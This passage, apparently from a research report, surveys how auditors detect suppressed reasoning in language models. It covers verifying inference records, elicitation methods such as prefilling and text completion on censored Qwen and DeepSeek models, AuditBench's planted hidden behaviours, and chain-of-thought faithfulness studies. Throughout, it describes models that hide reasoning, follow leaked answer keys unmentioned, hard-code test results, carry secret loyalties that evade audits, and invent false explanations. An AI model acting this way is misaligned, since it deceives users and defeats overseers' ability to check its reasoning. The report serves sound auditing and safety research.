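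The evidence is usually thinner for closed models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets error codes from Alibaba's Qwen3 Max as signs of a filter on the server, but accepts that testing only through cloud services may not fully separate the effects of filters from those of training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls this boundary "empirically opaque" in closed systems. Only the provider's record can settle whether a filter or training was responsible for an output.

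### Checking that the record is genuine

A provider could supply a record with a damaging passage removed. Running the model again on the same input can't reliably expose the removal, because a rerun often gives a different text even when nobody has tampered with the record. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

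The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling. The resulting tiny differences in the sums can change which of two closely scored tokens is chosen, after which the texts diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen3-235B gave 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of one prompt, even though the software always picked the highest-scoring token. Special software can keep the order constant, but it guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software.

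Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the recorded text without regenerating it. The verifier runs the whole text through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass to get the logits at every position. A common way to sample is to add random noise, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. The verifier can recreate that noise from the seed. Each token's score is the verifier's highest total minus the recorded token's total.

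With the earlier logits of 2 for "No" and 1 for "Yes", a temperature of 1, and noise of 0.4 and 1.3, the totals are 2.4 and 2.3, so the verifier expects "No". The gap is 0 if the record has "No". A recorded "Yes" would leave a gap of 0.1, which rounding might explain, but a token with a total of −5 would leave a gap of 7.4, which rounding could not explain.

In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Averaging the gaps over 300 tokens was enough to detect, almost perfectly, a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. Detecting subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, when the honest runs came from several types of hardware, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0.

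Token-DiFR should also detect edited records, though the experiments tested wrong settings and sampling bugs, not deletions. If a provider cuts a sentence from the chain of thought, every later token has the wrong context and probably the wrong noise. A wrong seed took about 100 to 500 tokens to detect, so a cut near the start of a long record should be detectable, but one near the end might not be. The auditor needs the whole chain of thought because the answer's tokens depended on it, and can't replay the generation from only the answer and a summary.

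*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save a fingerprint of the activations during generation. For every 32 new tokens, the fingerprint encodes the 128 largest values from the last layer in 258 bytes. Rounding affects large values least, so they should change little on different hardware. The verifier recomputes the values and rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. Honest runs on different processors and software had at most 28 mismatches.

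The tests included hidden system prompts, one of which told the model to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty, the kind of suppression an auditor might look for. That prompt caused at least 74 mismatches every time. TOPLOC produced no false positives or false negatives in these experiments, but Ong and colleagues expect small prompt changes and light fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

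A more serious weakness of fingerprints for this purpose is that, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, they show that a text and its activations belong together, but not that the model generated the text. A provider could edit the chain of thought, run the edited version through the model and save fingerprints that match perfectly. Token-DiFR is therefore the better check for missing passages if the auditor has the seed, though both methods require the model's weights.

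Cryptographic proofs let someone verify a record without having the weights. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the weights, and later proves that the committed model produced a given output. In 2025, Ong and colleagues estimated that an earlier system, zkLLM, would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model, assuming a separate proof for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens through the model, and a false proof has at most a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of passing.

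To avoid rounding problems, Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Its top choice of token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. The provider has to serve this version from the start, so an auditor cannot use Sable to check old records from an ordinary service. Sable's proofs also leak information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable is suitable mainly for open models.

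Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. *Maverick* (2026), which proposes a check that needs less computation, cites 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove a single token after a 1,024-token prompt and about 21 seconds to verify it. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. This is a significant gap for an auditor looking for omissions.

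Other designs give up some certainty for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a check that takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. The check assumes, with support from experiments, that different models' internal values are distinguishable.

A provider could prove that a record is genuine without letting anyone read it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove individual replies from closed models while keeping hidden prompts and hidden reasoning secret. A customer could confirm that the provider ran the advertised model with the promised amount of reasoning, but an auditor would still need the hidden text to find out what the answer left out.

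### What a genuine record leaves open

Suppose a model is asked whether 391 is prime, and the complete, genuine record contains only the question and the answer "No", with no chain of thought and no filtering. This record shows that the product around the model did not suppress any reasoning, but it would be the same whether the model found the factors in its activations or guessed.

A written "17 × 23" doesn't show whether the model divided by 17 either, since the model may have recalled it from memory or added it as decoration. Even a cryptographic proof that covers every multiplication in the forward pass doesn't show which ones, if any, amounted to dividing by 17.

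An auditor who also has the weights can use the record to recreate the activations that produced the answer, apart from small rounding differences, and look for the factors in them. Without the weights, the main option left is to question the model.

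## Drawing out withheld content by questioning

An auditor who can only question a model can still vary how they ask. A model that answers "Is 391 prime?" with just "No" may well reply "17 × 23" when asked for the factors. *Elicitation* means any technique for getting a model to show knowledge or ability that it doesn't show by default. It works surprisingly often, and in some experiments it beats tools that read the model's internals. But it produces new answers under new conditions, which limits what an auditor can infer about the original answer.

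### Ways of asking, and who can use them

The simplest technique is to ask again, since a fact missing from one randomly sampled answer may appear in the next. The auditor can also rephrase the question, for instance by asking for factors instead of a verdict, asking in a fresh session whether 17 divides 391, or adding an instruction to be truthful. In *few-shot prompting*, the auditor puts other questions with good answers before the real question, and the model tends to continue the pattern.

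In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "The factors of 391 are", and the model continues it. In *plain text completion*, the auditor leaves out the markers that show whose turn it is in a chat. The model then treats the input as a document to continue, as it did in pretraining, and habits it learned for conversations may not apply. The auditor can also show the model one of its own answers and ask whether it is accurate.

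In an ordinary chat window, a user can repeat a question, rephrase it or ask the model to judge its own answers. The user can also paste worked examples into a message, though this isn't quite the same as presenting them as the model's own earlier replies. Writing the start of the model's reply, removing the chat markers or adjusting the randomness requires a developer interface or a local copy of the model, and some providers have been removing these options from their developer interfaces.

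Anthropic's documentation describes prefilling as ending a request with a partial reply from the model, and notes that some models return an error if a developer tries it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both models return this error. The guide also tells developers to omit the settings that control randomness. It lists "reasoning_extraction" among the grounds for declining a request, so an auditor who asks outright for hidden reasoning may get a refusal unrelated to the subject.

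OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002. These models replaced OpenAI's older text-completion models, and in *GPT-4 API general availability* OpenAI said it had no plans to publicly release new models through the text-completion interface. Prefilling and plain completion are therefore now mostly techniques for models with public weights.

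### A test on censored models

Researchers usually test elicitation techniques on model organisms, whose artificial secrets may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead used models that Chinese developers had trained to censor political subjects, mainly Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When asked about the Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models often make false claims but occasionally answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge.

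The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 on which Qwen3-32B scored lowest for accuracy. A refusal got a middling score, so this selection favoured questions that drew false claims over ones that the model always declined. The researchers used ten of the 100 to tune the techniques and the other 90 to test them.

To get reference facts, they collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these subjects. They broke the answers into single facts and kept the more than 1,500 that appeared at least three times and passed a check by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They then collected ten answers per question with each technique. Gemini scored every answer's honesty from 0 to 100, covering accuracy and completeness, and recorded which facts the answer mentioned or contradicted.

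| Technique | Possible in a chat window? | Honesty score, Qwen3-32B | Answers contradicting a fact, Qwen3-32B | Honesty score, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Yes | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 |
| Instruction to be truthful | Roughly | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 |
| 16 worked examples | Roughly | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 |
| Prefilled reply | No | 53.4 | 29.0% | 23.1 |
| Model writes the user's next turn | No | 37.9 | 40.6% | 15.5 |
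| Plain text completion | No | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 |
| Removing a "refusal" direction from the weights | No | 55.2 | 23.4% | 26.1 |
| Steering (changing activations during generation) | No | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 |
| Fine-tuning on honest answers | No | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 |

GPT-4.1 mini scored 94.0 on the same questions and contradicted a fact in 3.9% of its answers.

Asking repeatedly helped even without a special technique. A single plain answer from Qwen3-32B mentioned 45% of the reference facts on average. Over ten answers, the model stated 69% of the facts more often than it contradicted them, and contradicted another 22% more often than it stated them. An auditor who didn't already know the truth would have trouble telling the two groups apart.

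Worked examples did best on Qwen3-32B. These were the model's own correct answers to general questions unrelated to the censored subjects. Filling the context with random chat exchanges also raised honesty notably, so Casademunt and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the presence of earlier conversation rather than its honest content. They suggest that models may forget their censorship training in longer conversations. But the score fell when the number of examples rose from 16 to 32.

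Telling a model to be honest did much less. Qwen3-32B's score rose by about ten points, but the model made false claims almost as often as before. When told to act as a neutral encyclopedia, the smaller model refused 35.4% of the time, up from 17.6%.

The best techniques also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1-0528's honesty score rose from 15.3 to 76.9 with worked examples and to 82.6 with plain text completion. Over ten answers with worked examples, it gave 92% of the reference facts, compared with 26% for plain questions. The score for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B rose from 27.1 to 50.5 with examples and to 75.6 with completion.

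No technique removed all the falsehoods. Plain completion on R1 came close, with contradictions in 5.6% of answers, not far above GPT-4.1 mini's rate. Some of the false statements in completions were the model's examples of what a censored AI would say. An automatic judge may not always distinguish these from the model's own claims.

None of the techniques supplied material on the censored subjects, so the extra facts must have come from the models. This is strong evidence that the models had the knowledge, but weaker evidence that a model recalled it when it produced any particular censored answer, since it may have started giving the official line without recalling anything else.

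### When the question supplies the answer

The text-completion prompt was heavily leading. It presented a transcript in which a "censored Chinese AI system" declined to answer the question, remarked that a more objective AI would answer differently, and left the model to write the lines of an "Unbiased AI". This is harmless when the auditor has reference facts to check the answers against, but if the auditor doesn't know the truth, the same prompt might lead a model that isn't withholding anything to invent a suppressed version of events.

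Rager and Bau ran into this problem with R1. They started its chain of thought with a sentence saying it remembered from its fine-tuning that it should not discuss sensitive topics, then introduced a list of points to avoid. R1 filled in the list with the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong, Tibetan independence and four other subjects. In Chinese, it listed broad categories, such as any misconduct by the government or the Communist Party. Although the researchers hadn't suggested any of the items, their wording implied that a list existed. They cautioned that they did not fully understand how such lists were causally connected to the model's behaviour.

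The items do match subjects on which other experiments found censorship, so the list was a good source of hypotheses. An auditor could then test each item with neutral questions. Trying the same leading words on a model without such restrictions would also help, by showing how readily it produces a list of its own.

Prefilling has the same weakness when the prefilled words contain a claim. For example, "The factors of 391 are" implies that the number is composite. A model that continues with 17 and 23 still gives the auditor useful evidence, because the auditor can multiply them to check and the prompt contained neither number. Elicited content is most convincing when it is specific, can be checked, and doesn't appear in the prompt.

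### Asking the model to judge its own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the two Qwen3 models to detect their own falsehoods. They either showed a model its own answer, presented as another model's work, and asked whether it was accurate, or asked it directly in a follow-up whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased.

When its own answers were presented as another model's, Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of the untruthful ones and 8.3% of the truthful ones. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on the two groups, was 86.3%. GPT-4.1 mini scored 91.8% on the same answers, so the censored model judged the truthfulness of its own answers nearly as well as an uncensored one did. The smaller model scored 83.2%, although it wrongly flagged 29.0% of its truthful answers.

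With the direct follow-up, balanced accuracy fell to 75.3% for Qwen3-32B and to 34.4%, worse than chance, for the smaller model. The smaller model produced an admission of a problem after 20.5% of its untruthful answers and 51.6% of its truthful ones. An auditor would therefore do better to paste an answer into a new session without saying where it came from, which any chat window allows.

These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy a little, because the researchers left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, and an auditor would also encounter those. Even so, self-judgment outperformed a probe (a simple classifier applied to a model's activations) on Qwen3-32B, by 86.3% to 71.3%, and roughly equalled it on the smaller model.

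A model that recognises its own answer as false has the knowledge needed to reject it, but it may not have used that knowledge while writing, as with the false claims that GPT-4 rejected in a fresh session. Checking a finished claim can be easier than producing a correct one, so a successful check afterwards doesn't show that the model checked the claim while writing it.

### When black-box tools beat white-box tools

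In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that an auditor with access to a model's internals won't necessarily find more than one without. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the models flatter every user. Others subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, or cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results and presenting this as a solution.

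Each behaviour came in four versions. The researchers taught it through either example conversations or invented documents that described the model behaving that way. They then trained the model not to confess by one of two methods, the tougher of which also penalised confessions.

The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent. In each run, it investigated a target until it had written 25,000 tokens and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs per target with each tool.

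The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, though it could also write the system prompt, which many consumer apps don't allow. Adding prefilling, plain text completion or having the target write the user's turn made practically no difference. But when another model generated a varied batch of prompts for the tool and returned all the results, success rose to 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for having the target write the user's turn and 51.6% for prefilling. Having the target write the user's turn had failed badly on the Qwen3 models, so a technique's results on one kind of model don't reliably predict its results on another.

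Each of these three did better than every white-box tool. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher training, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone. Steering the target towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced good evidence on their own often failed to help the agent, which they call the *tool-to-agent gap*. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent could prefill the target's response, it often supplied an opening the target would have written anyway.

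Some tools also distracted the agent. Targets under honesty steering admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but failed to interpret it. In the models that cheat on tests, a sparse autoencoder (a white-box tool that breaks activations down into interpretable features) picked out features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

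White-box tools therefore did badly partly because this agent used them badly, and a stronger agent or a human expert might do better. But the agent's poor use doesn't fully excuse the tools, because the researchers had built several stages of filtering into some of them to make their output easier to use, and an auditor needs tools that help in practice.

The black-box result also has a weakness, because most of the gain from text completion came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents, where its success rate passed 80%. Asking such a model to continue a document closely matches how it was trained. On models that had learned from conversations and had the tougher training against confession, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these training methods is closest to how a real model might come to hide something.

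Access to the weights can also improve the questioning. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes fine-tuned versions of a model describe what they have learned. The investigating agent succeeded in 59% of cases when the add-on was attached to the AuditBench models, compared with 53% using the next-best tool and 44% using the best ordinary white-box tool. The add-on needs white-box access, but the agent still gets its evidence by asking questions.

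AuditBench provides less evidence about suppressed reasoning than about hidden habits. An agent that reports "this model favours Russia" has identified a tendency but hasn't shown that the model weighed Russia's interests while writing any given answer. One of the planted behaviours, flattery, is visible in the output. Another is closer to suppression, since those models withhold information from users who might harm animals. The agent found this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but it only had to name the habit, not recover what the models had withheld.

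The behaviours are also narrow and deliberately planted, which may make them easier to find than faults that emerge gradually in ordinary training. The benchmark also didn't test whether auditors could tell if a particular computation took place, so an auditor can't assume that black-box tools would also work best for finding out whether a model divided 391 by 17 before it answered "No".

### What success and failure prove

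*Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of content that models can produce but ordinarily don't. Shigemura asked GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for short stories and practical advice about everyday difficulties such as deadlines and quarrels. None of the 300 answers, half of which were fiction, contained a solution without a causal mechanism, such as divine intervention or an obstacle that vanishes for no reason. When Shigemura asked the same models for examples of such solutions, they supplied them in 80% to 87% of attempts.

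The absence is probably real, though the evidence has gaps. Shigemura classified all the answers himself and gave the benefit of the doubt to any solution that could make sense within its story. He used the models through their web interfaces, so he couldn't control the exact versions. His requests for examples were an informal, unplanned check.

Shigemura describes the result as suppression. In the sense used for audits, that would require the models' reasoning about a deadline to have included divine intervention and their answers to have left it out. His experiment doesn't show this. The requests for examples named supernatural intervention and unexplained coincidence, so a model only had to elaborate on them. The resulting examples prove that the models can write such solutions when asked. It is at least as likely that the reasoning behind the original 300 answers never included a miracle,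 which would make this an unexpressed ability.

A model that answers "No" when asked whether 391 is prime, and later gives 17 × 23 on request, can produce the factors, but it may have guessed the first time. The second answer comes from a separate run with a different prompt, and may contain work the model had never done before.

Failure to elicit something is weaker evidence. Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce an example of a non-causal solution in 6 of its 30 attempts, but that doesn't show that it can't describe one, such as a miracle. Repeated failure is more informative, but not always decisive. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three small open models and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a classifier to judge from a model's activations whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the model never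 produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong answer the model had given.

After a thousand misses, the chance of a correct answer on each attempt is probably below 0.3%, so more attempts would have been nearly useless. The 9% may be slightly too high, because a classifier with no information would occasionally rank the right answer first by chance. Still, repeated sampling measures how likely a model is to say something, and that likelihood can be practically zero even when the model contains the information.

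A deliberately hidden behaviour can also escape more varied questioning. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty to a particular politician in models of three sizes. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it. Five questioning techniques, including prefilling and direct interrogation, never detected it when the auditor did not know who the politician was. When the auditor did know, the techniques detected it 0% to 17% of the time, depending on the technique and the model.

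How much a failed search should count depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a search that finds such behaviours 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers the probability to 30%. If the search finds them only 35.5% of the time, like AuditBench's agent with chat alone, the probability falls only to 39%. Real searches also raise false alarms, and an AuditBench agent that succeeds may have submitted nine wrong guesses along with the right one.

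A successful elicitation is enough for some audits, such as a test of whether a model has a dangerous ability. But an auditor who wants to know why an earlier answer left something out needs evidence from the run that produced that answer. The chain of thought is the easiest such evidence to read.

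## Comparing the chain of thought with the answer

An auditor who has both the raw chain of thought and the answer can compare them. If something appears only in the chain of thought, the model wrote it during that run and left it out of the answer.

Omissions from the chain of thought are harder to detect. A model might call 391 composite because something in the prompt suggested it, yet write a page of divisions without mentioning the suggestion. An auditor can't discover that influence by reading the text, but can plant an influence and check whether the text mentions it.

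### Planting a cue

Researchers usually make this comparison with multiple-choice questions. Suppose the question is which of 391, 397, 403 and 407 is prime, and the model correctly picks 397. The auditor asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is 391. If the model now picks 391, the cue probably changed its answer, and the auditor checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. The cue has to point to a wrong option, because a model that picks the right one may have worked it out without the cue.

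Models follow such cues fairly often without being trained to. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, before any such training, GPT-OSS-20B switched to the planted option on 26.1% of the questions it answered correctly without the cue, and Qwen3-4B did so on 19.8%.

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a suggested answer, or a pattern in the position of the correct options, could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. When models learned to exploit cues through reinforcement learning, the cues appeared in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time.

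Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and five types of cue. The cues were an answer attributed to a professor, a statement that the model had chosen the target option in an earlier conversation, a metadata tag containing the answer, a description of what an automatic grader expected, and an answer said to come from a leaked answer key. These cues changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

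R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its earlier figure. The two numbers aren't really comparable, because Young's cues were more explicit, the judge used a broader criterion, and the model may have changed.

The result depends heavily on the judge, even on identical data. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases for faithfulness in three ways. A search for telltale phrases gave 74.4%, the same search backed by a panel of three models gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. For the professor cue, the search with the panel gave 97.3% and Sonnet gave 53.9%. Nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but Sonnet's stricter criterion was whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model that mentions the professor, dismisses the opinion and then picks the professor's option anyway would pass the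 search with the panel but fail Sonnet's test.

The test also picks up some answers that would have changed without a cue. Young asked each plain question only once per model. A sixth cue, which only moved the target option to the top of the list, produced 186 switches in about 6,000 runs, while the claim about an earlier conversation produced 650. If most of the 186 were ordinary variation, a similar number of the 650 might be too, and in those cases the cue had no influence for the model to mention. An auditor can reduce this error by asking each plain question several times and dropping any whose answer varies.

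### What an unmentioned cue shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers infer too much when a chain of thought omits a cue. A chain of thought compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it will omit things that mattered. It is incomplete, but what it contains may still be part of how the model reached its answer.

They began with three small models and found, as usual, that at least 80% of the chains of thought didn't mention the cue. They then replaced those chains with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so the text had affected the answers even though it didn't name the cue.

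Their best evidence comes from giving a model the plain question together with the chain of thought it had written when the cue was present. Because the cue was gone, any rise in the probability of the planted option had to come through the text. If that probability was 5% with the chain written for the plain question and 35% with the chain written for the cued one, the text would account for a rise of 30 percentage points. For the professor cue, the effect through the text was reliably above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. A model can evidently write an argument that makes it more likely to answer 391 without writing down why it started to favour 391.

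Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question. For close to 90% of questions with the professor cue, Google's gemma-3-4b mentioned the cue in at least one of 16 chains. They take this as a sign that single chains are incomplete. But a model that mentioned the cue in only 13% of its chains would get nearly the same figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89, while still omitting the cue from most of them. The automatic judge was also poor, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real and it detected only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated the three-dots test on chains that contained none of the cue's words and reached the same conclusion, but the resampling figures still rely on that judge.

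Resampling has a more modest use in separating cues that a model sometimes mentions from those it almost never mentions. In the small models, extra attempts made little difference when the cue was a metadata tag or a set of black squares marking the answer.

### Written in the reasoning, missing from the answer

An auditor can apply the same test to the answer, checking whether it mentions the cues that appear in the chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the chain of thought and the answer separately for words such as "professor", "metadata" or "unauthorized" in 10,506 cases where the 12 models had followed a cue.

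| Where the cue's keywords appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Reading only the answers would therefore have missed more than half of the cases. The omission rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 23.7% for R1 to 93.0% for GPT-OSS-120B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

Keywords are a crude measure because they miss paraphrases, and a chain of thought several thousand words long may contain "source" or "evaluation" for reasons unrelated to the cue. About 6.5% of the outputs also hit a length limit, which Young estimates could have raised the overall rate by up to 3 points. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, does not rely on keywords alone. It extracts the answer the model settles on in its thinking, using the same rule as for the final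 answer, and compares the two. This would catch a model that reaches one conclusion in its thinking and returns another.

The examples in Young's paper differ a lot in how worrying they are. In an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was correct, noted that the answer key listed C, chose C, and answered with only that letter. This was the most common pattern among the models with high rates. A bare letter is a reasonable response to the prompt, which had told the models to "select exactly one answer", so the pattern is less damning than it looks.

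R1's answer to a question about diabetes is harder to excuse. Its chain of thought gave a medical reason for option B. R1 then followed the cue to option D and justified it by saying that dilute urine keeps mineral deposits off catheters, a claim that appeared nowhere in the chain of thought. A user would have taken this as the reason for the choice. In another case, GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its chain of thought that it would not explicitly state that D was false, "to avoid confusion". It planned the omission, although its stated purpose was clarity.

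### Setting a baseline for ordinary omission

Every answer leaves out most of the reasoning behind it, so an omission is informative only if it is more frequent than usual or of an unusual kind. Young's data allow a rough check. If GPT-OSS-120B were hiding embarrassing influences, it should have left out the leaked answer key more often than it left out the professor. The rates were close, at 95.9% for the answer key and 94.4% for the professor. The model seems to leave out nearly everything, which suggests that the omissions come from its terse format.

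Across all 12 models the gap was larger, with 62.7% for the leaked key and 38.7% for the professor. Some of the gap may be selective, but keyword matching exaggerates it. Step-3.5-Flash once justified an answer by referring to "the provided answer key" without saying the key was stolen. Such an answer discloses the key's influence but conceals how the model got the key, and it contains none of the keywords for that cue.

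Harmless influences can go unmentioned too. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that rarely acknowledges helpful hints may have no habit of reporting what influenced it, so its failure to mention a cue is weak evidence of concealment.

An auditor needs a baseline of ordinary questions that match the sensitive ones in length, format and language, and should ask for reasons in both sets to rule out one-letter answers. The auditor then counts how often the chain of thought relies on a consideration that the answer leaves out. If this happens in 30 of 100 ordinary cases and 70 of 100 sensitive ones, brevity would account for about 30 of the 70, and the other 40 need a different explanation, though the count doesn't show which 40 they are. To test whether a consideration mattered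 in a single case, the auditor can delete it from the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. An answer that substitutes a different reason, as R1's did, is much better evidence of suppression than one that gives no reason.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* used a small baseline in this way. The researchers asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and on 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming. They then traced the words of each topic from the prompt to the chain of thought and on to the answer.

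Except for the 12 prompts that produced an error or a blank reply, every prompt had at least one topic word appear in the chain of thought, so by this measure R1 did start reasoning about the subject. But in 72 cases (11.1% of the total), none of the topic words appeared in the answer. Most of these prompts criticised the Chinese government or called for collective action. All 20 baseline answers contained at least one topic word.

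Twenty answers are too few to establish much. If R1 drifted off the subject 11% of the time on every topic, a set of 20 answers would still include no such case about one time in ten. The pattern within the sensitive topics is more convincing. About a quarter of the prompts on historical issues drew some form of censorship, compared with none of the 37 on technology or the environment, even though all the prompts came from the same archive.

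The researchers also gave each of R1's chains of thought to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated V3's reply as the expected answer. R1's answers often lacked words that V3 had used, such as "transparency", "data" and "government". On broad topics, R1's answers more often contained "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the official newspaper *People's Daily*. The researchers infer that R1 removes facts and adds propaganda.

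This part of the study is weaker because V3 is a different model and received a block of reasoning as its whole prompt. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "comment", "dimension" and "objective", along with "suggestion" and "improve" for specific events. These words are typical of an essay review, and V3 may well have been reviewing the text it was given. Sampling R1 itself several times after the same chain of thought would give a fairer expected answer.

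### Inserting reasoning and asking about it

Auditors who can't see a model's chain of thought sometimes have to ask the model why it gave an answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how far such explanations can be trusted by writing part of the model's reasoning themselves.

They used 50 requests for lists in which each model nearly always included a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then started the model's chain of thought with a decision to leave that item out. One version gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Another gave a hateful reason, that Einstein was human and the writer hated humans. The model continued the chain of thought, wrote its list, and then had to explain why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

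| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the expected item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| The same, after a plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| The same, after a hateful reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Explanations that gave the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Explanations that gave the hateful reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

The first three rows show that text in the chain of thought can steer the answer. But "I should avoid Einstein" works more like an order than a step in an argument, so the rows don't show that a model's own reasoning steps usually steer its answer.

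The models mostly invented their explanations, saying, for example, that they had wanted a variety of fields. A milder version and one about wanting to deceive people gave similarly low rates, so the hateful wording wasn't the cause. In one published conversation, R1's reasoning before its explanation includes the sentence "But I can't reveal that irrational bias." An auditor reading that second chain of thought would have found the suppressed reason. However, the system prompt in that conversation had told R1 that its thinking was private, which encourages it to keep its thinking separate from its answer.

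Hao and colleagues included a control to test whether their judge could recognise an honest explanation. They inserted an uncontroversial reason for leaving someone out, such as that Newton lived in the wrong century, and the models repeated it more than 95% of the time. When they inserted nothing, 96% to 98% of explanations agreed with at least one reason in the chain of thought. But a model could pass both checks without consulting its earlier reasoning, because Newton's dates are an obvious reason to give. The results are therefore better evidence that the judge is accurate than that models normally report their reasoning. Anyone repeating the experiment should also confirm that the earlier chain of thought is still in the model's context when they ask the follow-up question.

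A model's later explanation is therefore least reliable where the auditor needs it most, when the real reason looks bad.

### Right answers after invalid derivations

A chain of thought can agree with the answer and still fail to support it. A model might write that 17 × 20 is 350 and 17 × 3 is 41, and add them to get 391. Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the conclusion that 391 is composite is still correct.

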